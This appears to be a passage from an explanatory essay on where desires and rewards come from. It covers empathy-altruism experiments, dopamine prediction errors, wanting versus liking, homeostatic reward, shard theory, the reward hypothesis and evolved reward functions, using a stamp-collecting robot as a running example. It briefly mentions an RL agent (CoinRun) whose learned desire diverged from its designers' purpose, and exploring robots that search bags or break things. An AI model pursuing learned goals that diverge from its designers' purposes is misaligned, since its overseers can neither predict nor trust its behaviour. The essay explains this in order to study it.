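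Leaving the room may not be much of an escape, however, because a student who feels for Elaine might expect to keep thinking about her all evening or to feel guilty. To test whether people help to avoid guilt, the researchers gave them a good excuse not to help. In one study, volunteers who wanted to take another student's shocks first had to pass a qualifying test. When the test was so hard that most people would fail, anyone who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer and then not try. People with little empathy did worse on the test when the standard was hard, while people with a lot of empathy did better. In another study, people with a lot of empathy were as willing to help a young woman when only two of seven earlier students had agreed to help her as when five had.

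Perhaps people help because it feels good to have helped. If so, they should be disappointed when the problem goes away before they can help. Batson and his colleagues created this situation by telling some participants that, by chance, the other person would no longer receive any shocks. The moods of participants with high empathy improved about as much as if they had prevented the shocks themselves.

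This result can't rule out that people help for a pleasure that depends only on the other person's relief. In 1989 Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed that people help in order to share the joy of the person they have helped. They reasoned that people with this motive should be less willing to help if they won't learn the outcome. Batson and his colleagues tested this prediction in 1991 and found that people with high empathy didn't help less when they expected no news.

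Sober and Wilson weren't convinced by the experiments. *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations* (Brunero, 2002) describes their view that psychologists have been unable to prove altruism exists because someone can always invent another internal reward to explain the results. Batson replied that the experiments had already excluded the explanations they offered. His argument seems stronger. Although someone can always invent another reward, as the philosophers did with stampyness, the rewards Batson tested led to definite predictions, and those predictions mostly failed for people with high empathy. The experiments don't establish how much everyday helping comes from empathy, and many of the students in them acted just as a hedonist would expect.

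### Which parents evolution would favour

Sober and Wilson thought that natural selection might settle what the experiments couldn't. Human children need help for many years, and parents who don't provide it risk having no grandchildren, so selection must have produced parents who want to help. It could have made them want their children's welfare for its own sake, or made them want only pleasure but feel good when their children do well and bad when they do badly. It could also have given them both kinds of motive. Sober and Wilson see no reason why the desire for children's welfare itself should have been less available to selection or harder to maintain. They argue that it would have been more reliable, and that purely selfish motives are therefore unlikely to have evolved.

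Part of their case is that a hedonist parent needs an extra step between believing that the child is in trouble and helping. The belief has to cause pain, and enough of it. The pleasure of seeing a child do well must also exceed the pleasure of chocolate ice cream. Stich replies that fear works the same way. Selection could have given us a plain desire to protect ourselves whenever we believe we are in danger. Instead it gave us an emotion, which has to be much stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. If selection produced fear that works this way, it could also have produced the parental distress that hedonism requires.

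Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with two motives to help would do so more reliably than a parent with one. If concern for the child and the wish to avoid distress each led a parent to help 90% of the time, and failed independently, a parent with both would help 99% of the time. Stich agrees that backups improve reliability, but they have drawbacks and often don't evolve. Humans have only one heart and one liver, for example.

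He takes another of their arguments more seriously. A parent who helps only to feel better has to believe that helping will make her feel better. If she gets up night after night for a crying baby and feels worse each time, she ought to learn that it doesn't, as Soares's robot would learn to leave the dice alone once the trader had gone. (Stich notes that she might conclude only that she had chosen the wrong kind of help.) She could also lose the belief through bad evidence or a bad theory, and then she would have no reason to look after the child. A parent who wants the child's welfare for its own sake doesn't need this belief.

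Stich replies that the hedonist parent may not depend on an ordinary belief either. Our minds also contain what he calls *sub-doxastic* states, which work like beliefs in some respects but hardly change in response to evidence. According to Noam Chomsky, speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and false opinions about those rules don't alter how they speak. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke think that children are born with assumptions about physical objects that continue to influence them after they have learned better theories. A parent might hold "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad" as a sub-doxastic state. Her desire to help would then be as dependable as an intrinsic one, even though helping would still be a means of avoiding pain. Stich doesn't claim that parents are like this, only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled it out.

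That seems enough to defeat the argument from reliability, but the child's welfare then counts as an end for the parent, by the test that showed the dice were only a means for the robot. If we convinced her that helping would bring her no relief, she would go on helping, because the fixed state doesn't respond to what she believes. Stich calls the child's welfare a means because a desire to avoid pain produces and sustains her desire for it. The two descriptions would predict different behavior only if she stopped minding pain altogether, and nobody can arrange that. Stich also gives no direct evidence that parents have this kind of fixed state.

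In any case, an argument about parents wouldn't explain a donation to strangers. Stich has remained sceptical. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (Stich, 2013), he suggests that looking for such an explanation may be premature, since it is far from clear that psychological altruism exists.

### How far people resemble the stamp collector

Soares's point about access applies to people almost unchanged. The mother has to predict her own future feelings, just as she has to predict what will happen to the child, and people are often wrong about both.

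The rest of the parallel is weaker. Soares could say what his robot wanted because he had made up its program, but nobody can read the mother's. His robot also refused every offer to raise its counter, whereas people often accept such offers. Someone who takes a painkiller for a headache wants to change an inner state and wants nothing further from it. So people can't want only things outside themselves, as the robot wanted only stamps. The serious alternative to hedonism is that people want pleasure and other things too, which Batson, Sober and Wilson all believe. The empathy experiments are the best evidence for this view, and they are hard to explain for any hedonist who thinks that people choose by the pleasure they expect to get.

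Hedonism is harder to refute if it is about present feelings. On this view, the mother jumps because the thought of jumping is less painful to her than the thought of standing still. People may well choose this way, though wanting something and enjoying it seem to depend on partly different brain processes, which makes it less clear that the feeling involved is pleasure. But the stamp robot also chooses by comparing numbers, and it wants stamps, not high numbers. If the mother's feelings play the same role as those numbers, they explain how she chooses, but what she wants is still for the child to live.

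In principle, one could tell the difference by offering her a drug that would make the thought of the child's death pleasant. If she wanted the pleasant feeling, she would have a reason to take it. If the feeling only reflects how much she cares about the child, she would refuse, because she would expect the drug to leave her standing still as the car came toward the child.

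## How people come to want things in the course of a life

Natural selection could have given parents a desire for their children's welfare, but it can't have given anyone a desire for stamps, which didn't exist before 1840. The robot's builder, who grew up among collectors, must have come to want stamps during her life, starting from whatever her brain found rewarding before she had learned anything.

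Psychologists call food, water and warmth *primary rewards*. Barto, Singh and Lewis write in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that primary rewards work through processes that evolution hard-wired. A *secondary reward* is rewarding because the animal has learned that it predicts a primary one. Company would be a secondary reward if infants loved their mothers only for bringing milk. Harry Harlow tested this in the 1950s by giving infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother, even when only the wire one gave milk. Barto and colleagues make a similar argument about exploration. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to anything else they like.

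A small child in a family of stamp collectors gets several rewards that might become connected with stamps, such as a warm lap, her father's attention and a picture she hasn't seen before.

### Dopamine and errors of prediction

The best-known account of how such connections form involves dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release into areas involved in motivation and action. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) discusses experiments in which monkeys learned to touch a lever when a light came on, and received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at exactly the time the juice was due.

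Schultz and his co-authors concluded that these neurons don't report reward itself. They report the difference between the reward the animal gets and the reward it predicted:

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received, V is the value the animal predicts at a given moment, and γ is the discount for delay. A positive δ means things turned out better than predicted. δ then corrects the prediction.

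Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and each trial moves the value of the light halfway towards the reward that followed it. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0. The first trial raises the light's value from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial, the error when the light comes on is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.75.

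| Trial | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 0.90 | 0 |
| After long training, without juice | 0.90 | −1 |

The light now has a learned value, as the shop door did for the stamp robot. (The published model also represents how long ago the light came on, so it can predict when the juice will arrive.) If the builder's father beamed whenever she found a stamp, the sight of a stamp could acquire value in the same way.

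The theory may also help explain why collectors are hard to satisfy. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) argues that each positive error raises the prediction, so the next reward has to be better to produce the same response. On this account, a stamp that thrilled her at six would barely excite her at twelve.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. There is also causal evidence from experiments on rats. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it normally learns nothing about a second cue presented with the light, because the food is no surprise. But when researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue.

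But many dopamine neurons respond in other ways, and some signals concern things with no reward value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also followed errors in predicting neutral cues. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, cues that came before artificial bursts of dopamine didn't acquire value. Instead, the rats learned which events followed the cues. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will probably arrive at either a much improved theory or a different one. So it's still unclear whether dopamine made stamps attractive to the builder directly or led her to learn that stamps make her father smile.

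### Wanting and liking

Experiments by Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, went against the view that dopamine is the brain's pleasure signal. Many researchers had held this view, including Berridge himself. He needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on an animal's willingness to work, so he used facial expressions. Human infants, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

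*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers used a nerve poison to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas of rats. Afterwards, the rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution directly into their mouths, the rats showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment. They could also learn to dislike the taste after it had been paired with illness, so their expressions weren't just a fixed reflex.

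Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) studied the opposite change in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards*. Their mice had a mutation that left 70% more dopamine than normal at the junctions between neurons. The mice were more strongly motivated to get a sweet reward at the end of a runway, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no extra enjoyment.

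Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means this dopamine-driven pull, because it can differ from what a person consciously desires. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which happy, neutral or angry faces were flashed at thirsty people too briefly for them to notice. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those shown neutral ones, and those shown angry faces poured and drank less. Their reported moods didn't change. In addiction, the pull can last for months or years after someone stops taking a drug, even if they sincerely want to stay off it and no longer expect to enjoy it much.

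Edmund Rolls doesn't divide motivation in this way. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes his theory that the brain specifies a goal once, and that this specification produces both the work to obtain the goal and the feeling on getting it. The paper treats Berridge's "wanting" as learned approach to cues, which can influence deliberate action. Even so, the rats' behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that enjoying something is enough to make an animal pursue it. Conversely, a collector whose pleasure in stamps has faded might still feel drawn to every stamp shop she passes.

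### A world without reward signals

In the juice experiments, r was whatever the experimenters delivered, but outside a laboratory nobody delivers it. In *Where does value come from?*, the Oxford psychologists Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox". A video game gives a learning program points, but the world gives an animal only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and the animal has to work out for itself what they are worth.

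People may want things because evolution built in fixed mechanisms that turn certain sensations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs like hunger, but they argue that a fixed conversion from taste to reward can't explain why the same hamburger is worth less to someone who has eaten, is nervous about an exam or is a committed vegetarian. A defender of ordinary reinforcement learning could treat hunger as part of the environment, even though it is inside the body. Juechems and Summerfield find it harder to believe that moods and moral attitudes are part of the environment too.

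Another answer is curiosity and the other internal rewards that engineers build into artificial agents. Juechems and Summerfield point out that these rewards usually supplement one that somebody else designed, so they are only part of the answer.

The answer they favour is that reward is movement towards a desired state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked this out for the body. They describe an animal's condition, H, by a list of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level, or *set point*. The animal's drive, D, is its distance from the set points:

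D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the quantities, h is the present level of each and h* its set point. The numbers n and m determine how much large shortages count compared with small ones. If something the animal consumes changes its condition by K, the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 3 units short of water and lacks nothing else has a drive of 9. Drinking one unit lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 5. The same drink gives a reward of 1 if the animal is only 1 unit short, and −1 if it has had enough. If the animal is 3 units short of both water and food, the reward is only about 2.9, because hunger keeps the drive high. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence for this kind of interference between needs, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

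An animal like this can't earn extra reward by making itself thirsty and then drinking. Going straight from a shortage of 3 to none earns 9. Going first to a shortage of 6 loses 27, and drinking from there earns 36, so the total is again 9. Without discounting, the animal would be indifferent between the two routes, which would be dangerous for a living creature. Discounting makes the detour worse, because the loss comes first and therefore counts for more. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

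The body takes a while to absorb a drink, so the animal has to estimate the effect from the taste. This would explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Water by either route made them stop drinking. It would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which tastes nourishing but isn't. But calling this an estimation error is close to saying that animals pursue some tastes for their own sake. Juechems and Summerfield concede that some behaviour depends on liking alone, such as buying shoes on impulse.

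Experiments with salt provide more direct evidence that bodily state affects value. Laboratory animals almost never lack sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports that when researchers deprive them of it, a cue that used to accompany an unpleasantly salty taste becomes attractive, which the cue's past rewards can't explain.

### Set points for stamps

Juechems and Summerfield extend the theory beyond the body by suggesting that people form new set points as they learn, for things like financial security, moral worth or professional status. A schoolgirl who wants to become a lawyer picks that state as her goal and then does what brings her closer to it, such as studying for her exams instead of going out. She doesn't compare every possible future by the reward it would bring. At ten, the builder might have had ten stamps from a set of twelve. Either missing stamp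 would have brought her closer to the full set, but a duplicate wouldn't have.

Some evidence supports this theory. In one study, people made a series of unrelated gambles, and activity in a region at the front of the brain followed their total winnings, although the total was irrelevant to each choice. Juechems and Summerfield also cite taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a fixed sum, even on days when customers are plentiful, but the economist Henry Farber found in a much larger set of New York records that drivers mostly work longer when earnings are high. Collectors who complete one set usually start another, so a set point for stamps would have to move. The theory explains how a goal could generate reward once somebody has it, but not why this child formed that goal.

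### How means become ends

Rats offer a simple case of learning what a goal is worth. Bernard Balleine (1992) trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for food pellets, then made them hungry and gave them the lever without pellets. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten those pellets while hungry. Anthony Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*, meaning that an animal has to experience an outcome in a given state before that state changes how hard it will work for the outcome. Similarly, the rats that came to dislike sugar had to taste it again before their dislike affected the earlier of two actions. How attractive a salt cue is, by contrast, changes without such experience, which suggests that cues and deliberate actions get their values in partly different ways.

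But the pellets were still worth having only because the rats were hungry. Gordon Allport, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that people's adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. His example is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He may now be a rich banker, but he longs for the sea more than ever. Allport thought that tracing this longing back to the sailor's need for food doesn't explain why he has it now.

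This describes the builder well if she began collecting to please her father and carried on after he lost interest. But it is a weak explanation. Most things people do for money never become passions, and Allport's critics asked why people come to want some means for their own sake and not others. The sea may also have given the sailor other rewards all along, such as excitement and friends, in which case his motive still depended on reward, though on different rewards than before.

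Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, whose *self-determination theory* is among the most influential accounts of human motivation, offer a partial answer to the critics. They describe stages by which people take over aims that come from others:

- With *external* regulation, the child sorts stamps to get pocket money.
- With *introjected* regulation, she sorts them because she would feel guilty otherwise.
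- With *identified* regulation, she considers the collection worth keeping up.
- With *integrated* regulation, that judgement fits with the rest of what she values.

Ryan and Deci reserve "intrinsic motivation" for activities that people enjoy in themselves, so they count even the last stage as extrinsic. They hold that people move further through the stages when they feel free, competent and close to the people whose aims they are adopting. In a 1994 experiment, Deci and colleagues asked people to do the dull task of watching for dots of light on a screen. Some people got a reason for doing it, an acknowledgement that it might be boring, and a request worded as a choice. The more of these they got, the longer they tended to continue when left alone and free to stop. Among people who got few of them, those who continued tended to report enjoying the task less and feeling less free, as one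 would expect if guilt was driving them. The experiment lasted only part of a day, however, so it doesn't show whether these conditions help people keep up an activity for decades, as they might a hobby.

The builder's parents encouraged her hobby, but their encouragement may not be the reason she has it. Parents also give their children genes, so children could share their parents' interests without any encouragement. Betsworth and colleagues (1994) compared twins and adoptive families and attributed about 36% of the differences in people's vocational interests to genes and only about 9% to growing up in the same home. They attributed the rest to experiences that siblings don't share and to measurement error. These figures are for broad interests, so they don't rule out that some children take up a specific hobby, such as stamp collecting, because of a parent. Even a child who inherited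 a liking for order and detail would need to come across stamps before wanting to collect them.

Children also acquire preferences from other children. Leann Birch (1980) seated each preschool child at lunch with others who preferred a vegetable the child liked less. Within four days, many of the children were choosing that vegetable first, and the change was still there weeks later. This shows that children can acquire a preference from company without any adult rewarding them for it. It doesn't establish the more general claim, which Judith Rich Harris made in the 1990s, that peer groups shape personality far more than parents do.

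### Habit, learned value or a new desire

Suppose the builder kept collecting after her father stopped praising her for it. She might have been after some other reward. If not, she might have had a habit, a learned value or a new intrinsic desire. We can't tell which just by taking away the praise, so the table adds two more tests.

| What keeps her collecting | The praise stops | Her usual shop closes | Years pass in which stamps lead to nothing else she wants |
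|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, with stamps as the means | She stops once she knows | She finds another shop only if there is still praise to be had | She stopped long ago |
| A habit | She continues in the usual setting | She doesn't look for another shop | She continues as long as the setting stays the same |
| A learned value | She continues at first | She looks for another shop | Her interest fades |
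| An intrinsic desire | She continues | She looks for another shop | Her interest lasts |

The closed shop distinguishes a habit from a learned value because a habit attaches an action to a situation, while something with a learned value can motivate new actions. Only the last column separates a learned value from an intrinsic desire, and it is almost impossible to observe in people. A stamp collector keeps making small discoveries and seeing friends from the club, and any of these could maintain the learned value of stamps. Persistence isn't enough to show an intrinsic desire either, since an addict's "wanting" can last for years while the person wishes to be rid of it. Whether someone would choose to keep a want is useful further evidence.

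On Schroeder's theory, a desire for stamps would be intrinsic once stamps counted as a reward in their own right and drove further learning. This distinction seems sensible in principle, but it is still hard to apply in practice because a secondary reward also drives learning for as long as its value lasts.

### Two hypotheses about the whole process

Steven Byrnes, in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), proposes that the brain has two subsystems, which would explain how innate rewards lead a person to want stamps. In his account, the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits and supplies reward. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up most of the brain, starts with no knowledge of the world and learns everything within a lifetime.

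The innate part can't contain a circuit for stamps, or even a concept of them. The learning part forms the concept and also learns to predict the innate part's response from whatever the child is thinking about. If stamps have regularly come before her father's approval, and approval is innately rewarding, the thought of a stamp begins to predict reward. The thought becomes attractive, and so do plans that contain it. She then wants stamps, even when she isn't thinking about approval.

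The most disputed part of this hypothesis is the claim that the cortex starts without knowledge. If Carey and Spelke are right that children are born with assumptions about physical objects, some of that knowledge may be in the cortex. Byrnes could reply that innate circuits elsewhere guide infants' attention so that they learn such things very quickly. Approval is harder to explain, because an innate circuit would have to recognise that another person is pleased, while the learning part of the brain has to acquire the idea of another person. Byrnes has offered only a sketch of how this could work.

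Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's *The shard theory of human values* (2022) starts from similar assumptions and extends Turner's argument about pizza. A *shard* is a set of tendencies that reward has strengthened in similar situations, and that becomes active in situations like those. As a toddler, the builder grabs a bright stamp from her grandmother's table, and her grandmother laughs. The reward strengthens whatever led to the grab. Once she can plan, these tendencies make her more likely to choose plans that lead to stamps, such as asking to visit her grandmother. Her values are a collection of such shards. The one for stamps might be strong in her grandmother's living room and almost inactive at school. It would also be about stamps rather than reward, as in the pizza example.

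Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that genes account for much of the variation in people's values and a shared home accounts for little. If rewarded circumstances formed our values, one might expect growing up in the same home to make children's values more alike. Defenders can answer that genes affect what a child finds rewarding and which circumstances she seeks out. That answer makes the theory compatible with the twin studies but harder to test, and the theory doesn't yet let us predict which shards a childhood will produce. Reinforcement history alone doesn't explain the salt experiments either, since the animals had only ever experienced the cue with a taste they disliked.

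## Where reward functions come from: designers and evolution

Neither the builder nor her robot chose their own rewards. She wrote the robot's reward function for a purpose, while her innate rewards came from natural selection. In both cases, rewards affect behaviour only through learning, and the reward function that describes the desired result most exactly isn't always the best one to learn from.

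### Turning a purpose into a reward

The builder wants a full album, but the training software needs a rule that assigns numbers. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that such a rule always exists. According to his *reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives.

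Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does, in order. Because outcomes are uncertain, the preferences also have to cover lotteries over histories. A reward function captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. Four of their five requirements come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

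- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the builder prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers red stamps to blue ones and blue ones to green ones, she prefers red to green.
- *Independence*: if she prefers red to blue, she also prefers a coin flip between red and green to a coin flip between blue and green.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks them red, blue, green, some gamble between red and green is exactly as good to her as blue for certain.

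Preferences that meet these four requirements yield a utility for every history. One could then reward the robot at each step with the amount by which the utility has just risen. But that amount may depend on everything that has happened since the robot was switched on, and a robot with limited memory couldn't compute it. The fifth requirement makes sure that the reward depends only on the latest step:

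u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is one step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), which may shrink the difference but can't reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward function of this kind exists if and only if the preferences meet all five requirements.

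A reward function can fail to capture even an ordinary goal. Suppose a builder wants her robot to buy two stamps, one red and one blue, and has no use for duplicates. Blue must earn more reward than red if the robot has just bought red, but less if it has just bought blue. No reward based only on the latest purchase can meet both conditions. A reward can meet them if the robot also observes what is in the album, because the reward can then depend on which stamp is missing.

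A limit on average spending violates independence instead. If she wants as many stamps as possible at an average cost of no more than €10, she prefers one stamp for €10 to three for €14, because €14 is over the limit. But if a coin flip decides whether the purchase goes ahead, the average costs fall to €5 and €7, both within the limit, and she prefers the chance of three stamps. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that their theorem doesn't cover goals with such constraints.

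### The designer's goal and the agent's

The theorem applies whether the preferences are the agent's own or a designer's. If they are the agent's own, it can work out the reward from what it observes. A designer sends the reward from outside and may see more than the agent does. For example, if the builder recognises a forgery that the robot's camera can't detect, she can give it a reward of 0, and the robot will get different rewards for two stamps that look the same to it.

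The mathematics is nearly the same whether a reward function represents the agent's preferences or its builder's. If the preferences are the agent's, reward summarises what the agent already wants. If they are the builder's, reward ranks robots as the builder would, and we can't infer from that ranking what a robot trained on the reward will want.

Reward functions also can't express a wish about what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories. Suppose the builder wants a robot that would choose a stamp over ten points, but nobody will ever offer it that choice. A robot that would choose the stamp and one that would choose the points then produce identical histories, so every reward function scores them equally. Her wish doesn't count as a goal in the theorem's sense, though it might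 be what she cares about most.

David Abel, who worked on the proof, has also criticised how his field uses the hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that anyone who writes down a reward function treats their purpose as meeting all five requirements, whether or not it does. Completeness is the most doubtful requirement. Some philosophers think that happiness and justice can't be compared, and it isn't obvious how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the builder were indifferent between keeping her grandmother's stamp and completing a set, adding one euro to either option would decide her choice, but it wouldn't if she couldn't compare them.

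Independence also rules out some common attitudes to risk. Many people would take a sure million dollars over a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. This pattern, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, violates independence.

Abel and colleagues want to keep reward, but they ask researchers to notice what a reward function leaves out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. That seems fair, although a robot that has to choose between the grandmother's stamp and the set will do something in any case. A reward function determines how the two compare, perhaps before the builder has thought about it.

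### Purposes, desires and goals in robots

Bowling and colleagues' designer has preferences about every possible history, but real designers also build robots for places they have never seen. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) discuss robots that explore on their own, driven by rewards for novelty or surprise. Such a robot can become fixated on anything that produces an interesting effect. It might learn little that its users need, search somebody's bag or break fragile things.

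Their framework separates what people want from what the robot represents. A *purpose* belongs to the designer or user, for example "fruit sorted into different containers". A *desire* is the robot's internal representation of the purpose, and it isn't tied to any particular surroundings. A *goal* is a specific state that satisfies the desire in one place, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case. ("Desire" is a technical term here, and a philosopher with a stricter theory of desire needn't accept that the robot has any.)

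Baldassarre and colleagues call a desire that designers build into a robot a *need*, such as keeping the battery charged. They call a desire that the robot learns, typically from a user, a *mission*. Learning a mission still requires something built in, such as a need or a learning mechanism that makes the robot find out what the user wants. So although a user may supply the content of the desire, an explanation of why the robot adopted it leads back to a designer.

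The framework also distinguishes two mistakes that can produce the same behaviour. If the stamp robot fetches pictures of stamps from a catalogue, it may have the desire its builder intended but have misjudged what satisfies it in a new shop, or it may have learned to want small colourful rectangles. Baldassarre and colleagues call a desire aligned if it picks out the same states as the purpose does in every domain. This definition is useful, but nobody can check every domain. By this standard, the CoinRun agent was misaligned throughout its training, although this showed only when the researchers moved the coin.

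### The best reward for a limited learner

A designer who cares only about results might as well reward the result. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can be a mistake, using evolution as their model. They imagine a search through possible reward functions for the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness:

r* = arg max over r of E(env ~ P) E(h ~ ⟨A(r), env⟩) [F(h)]

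A(r) is a learning agent A with reward function r. The search draws an environment from a distribution P, and the agent's life there produces a history h. F(h) is the fitness of that life, such as the number of offspring. The two E's average over environments and over the agent's possible lives in each. The best reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average fitness. This outer search looks for rewards that lead such agents to fitness, and inside it each agent spends its life searching for behaviour that earns reward.

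In one of their simulations, the agent is a bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and walls separate the corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are in the same square. The bird lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats.

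The bird keeps count of what followed each action in each situation, uses the counts as its world model, and always takes the action that looks best according to the latest version. But the model is flawed because it is based only on the present observation, which leaves out which corridors the bird has just checked.

Singh and colleagues gave the bird a reward with two parts:

reward = βF × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + βc × (1 − 1/c)

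where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. The second part is close to 1 for something it hasn't done for a long time and 0 for something it did a moment ago. The researchers searched for the best pair of weights, testing the birds in 200 randomly sampled environments.

| Reward function | Weight on eating (βF) | Weight on novelty (βc) | Worms eaten, on average |
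|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best one found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating does far worse than one that moves at random. Its model predicts food where it has found food before, but the next worm won't be there, and in most environments the bird gets stuck. The best bird has the same faulty model, yet it eats nearly seven times as many worms as the random bird because a reward for novelty keeps it moving systematically through the corridors.

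Fitness was among the candidates, so the best reward function could not have done worse than fitness. The size of the difference is informative, and it comes from the bird's limitations. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked would need only about nine steps per worm, and could eat more than 1,100 in a lifetime without any reward for novelty. Unlike evolution, the simulation also depends on the researchers' choices. They included novelty as a possible ingredient because they expected it to help, and they searched through the weights directly instead of letting birds breed.

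In a second, related simulation about play, an agent could open two boxes, but they contained no food during the first half of its life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than doing nothing. Agents with this reward practised on the empty boxes and were ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents neglected to eat.

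Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between rewards for things like food and rewards for things like play. Both exist because they led to fitness, though food did so more directly. Barto and colleagues make the same argument in a shorter account. The argument is about how rewards came to exist, so it is compatible with an agent pursuing some things as ends and others as means. A bird that is rewarded for exploring doesn't explore in order to eat, because then it would need no separate reward for exploring.

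### Rewards without a designer

In the bird simulation, somebody still measured fitness and compared the scores. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether creatures could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Each creature in their artificial world inherited two neural networks. One chose its actions and changed as the creature learned. The other evaluated how good the creature's situation was, and stayed fixed for life. Learning made an action more likely if the evaluation rose after it, and less likely if the evaluation fell.

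Creatures in this world received only sensations, with no signal that food was good. A creature that inherited a liking for the sight of food learned to approach it and tended to live long enough to reproduce, unlike one that inherited a liking for predators and learned to approach them. Good evaluations therefore spread without anyone choosing them, which is one explanation of where reward comes from.

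Ackley and Littman compared simulated populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one. Those that could do both survived to the end of the simulation most often. They also ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit. At first, selection mainly preserved the genes for evaluating food correctly. Later it mainly preserved the genes that made creatures approach food from birth, so a behaviour that early generations had learned through an inherited liking for food became innate. The population eventually died out. Because the study used a single artificial world, it shows that selection can produce useful rewards but not how often it does.

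### Carrying out adaptations

As Turner pointed out, evolution selected for reproductive success without making people devoted to it. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, expressed this by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and animals that have it act on it whether or not it still helps.

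A liking for sweet food is the usual example. For people who lived on wild food, sweetness was a good sign of ripe fruit and energy. It is a poor guide in a supermarket, but soft drinks still taste as good as they would if energy were scarce. People even buy sweeteners that contain no energy, much as animals work for saccharin.

Contraception separates the desire for sex from its evolutionary benefit. Many couples use it to satisfy that desire without having children. If people wanted above all to spread their genes, they would refuse contraception, and men would compete to donate to sperm banks.

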